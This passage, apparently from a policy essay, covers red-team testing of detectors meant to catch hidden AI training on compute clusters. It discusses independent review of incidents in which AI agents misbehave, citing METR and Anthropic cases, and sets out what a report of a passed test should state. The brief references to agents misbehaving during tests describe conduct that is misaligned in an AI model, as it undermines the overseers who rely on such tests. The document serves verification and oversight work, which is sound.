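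All these arrangements depend on the company's continued consent, which would be a weakness in an agreement between states. The states could instead hire the testers through a common fund, and each could add attacks that the other may not remove. A neutral panel could decide what to redact, using a list fixed before the test. This would take longer to negotiate than a private contract, and the states might disagree about who is neutral.

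Accidents during the tests also need independent review. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents misbehave, and to have outside researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings. The organisers of a verification exercise could accept the same duties as a condition of using a live cluster.

### Reporting a passed test

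Anthropic tested its models before release, but those tests did not reveal how severe the problem was. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its scope. Similarly, a verification system can withstand every attack in a test plan and fail against one that nobody included. A report that a system passed therefore has to describe the attacker, the scope and the date in enough detail for readers to see what was not tested.

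The report should give the attacking team's skills, size, working time, budget and knowledge of the detector. If agents did the testing, it should name the models and state whether they could share information. Its description of the scope should cover the hardware, software versions, declared work, classes of attack and anything the rules prohibited. It should also give the number of attempts, the false-alarm rate during the same period, and any runs that ended early. It should state who paid and who could change the text. The statement about redactions on the first page of METR's report on the OpenAI incident is a good example.

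An invented example shows how short the main statement can be:

*From 1 to 26 March 2027, four hardware specialists with a complete copy of detector version 3.2 made 60 attempts to hide training in live inference on 16 H100 chips. The detector caught all 60. It wrongly flagged 0.5% of permitted chip-hours. The rules prohibited attacks on the power supply.*

If the 60 attempts were independent, attacks of the same kind could still succeed up to about 5% of the time, at the 95% confidence level. The attempts provide no evidence about attacks on the power supply or about a cluster of 10,000 chips.

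The report should also list events that would make the result out of date, such as a software update, a new type of chip, a leak of the detector or the publication of a new disguise. If the operator in the example installs new firmware in April, the March result no longer applies to its cluster, and the red team has to repeat the attacks the change could affect. The organisers should keep the original report available and add dated corrections, since a closer look can change the findings, as it did for Anthropic between July and September.
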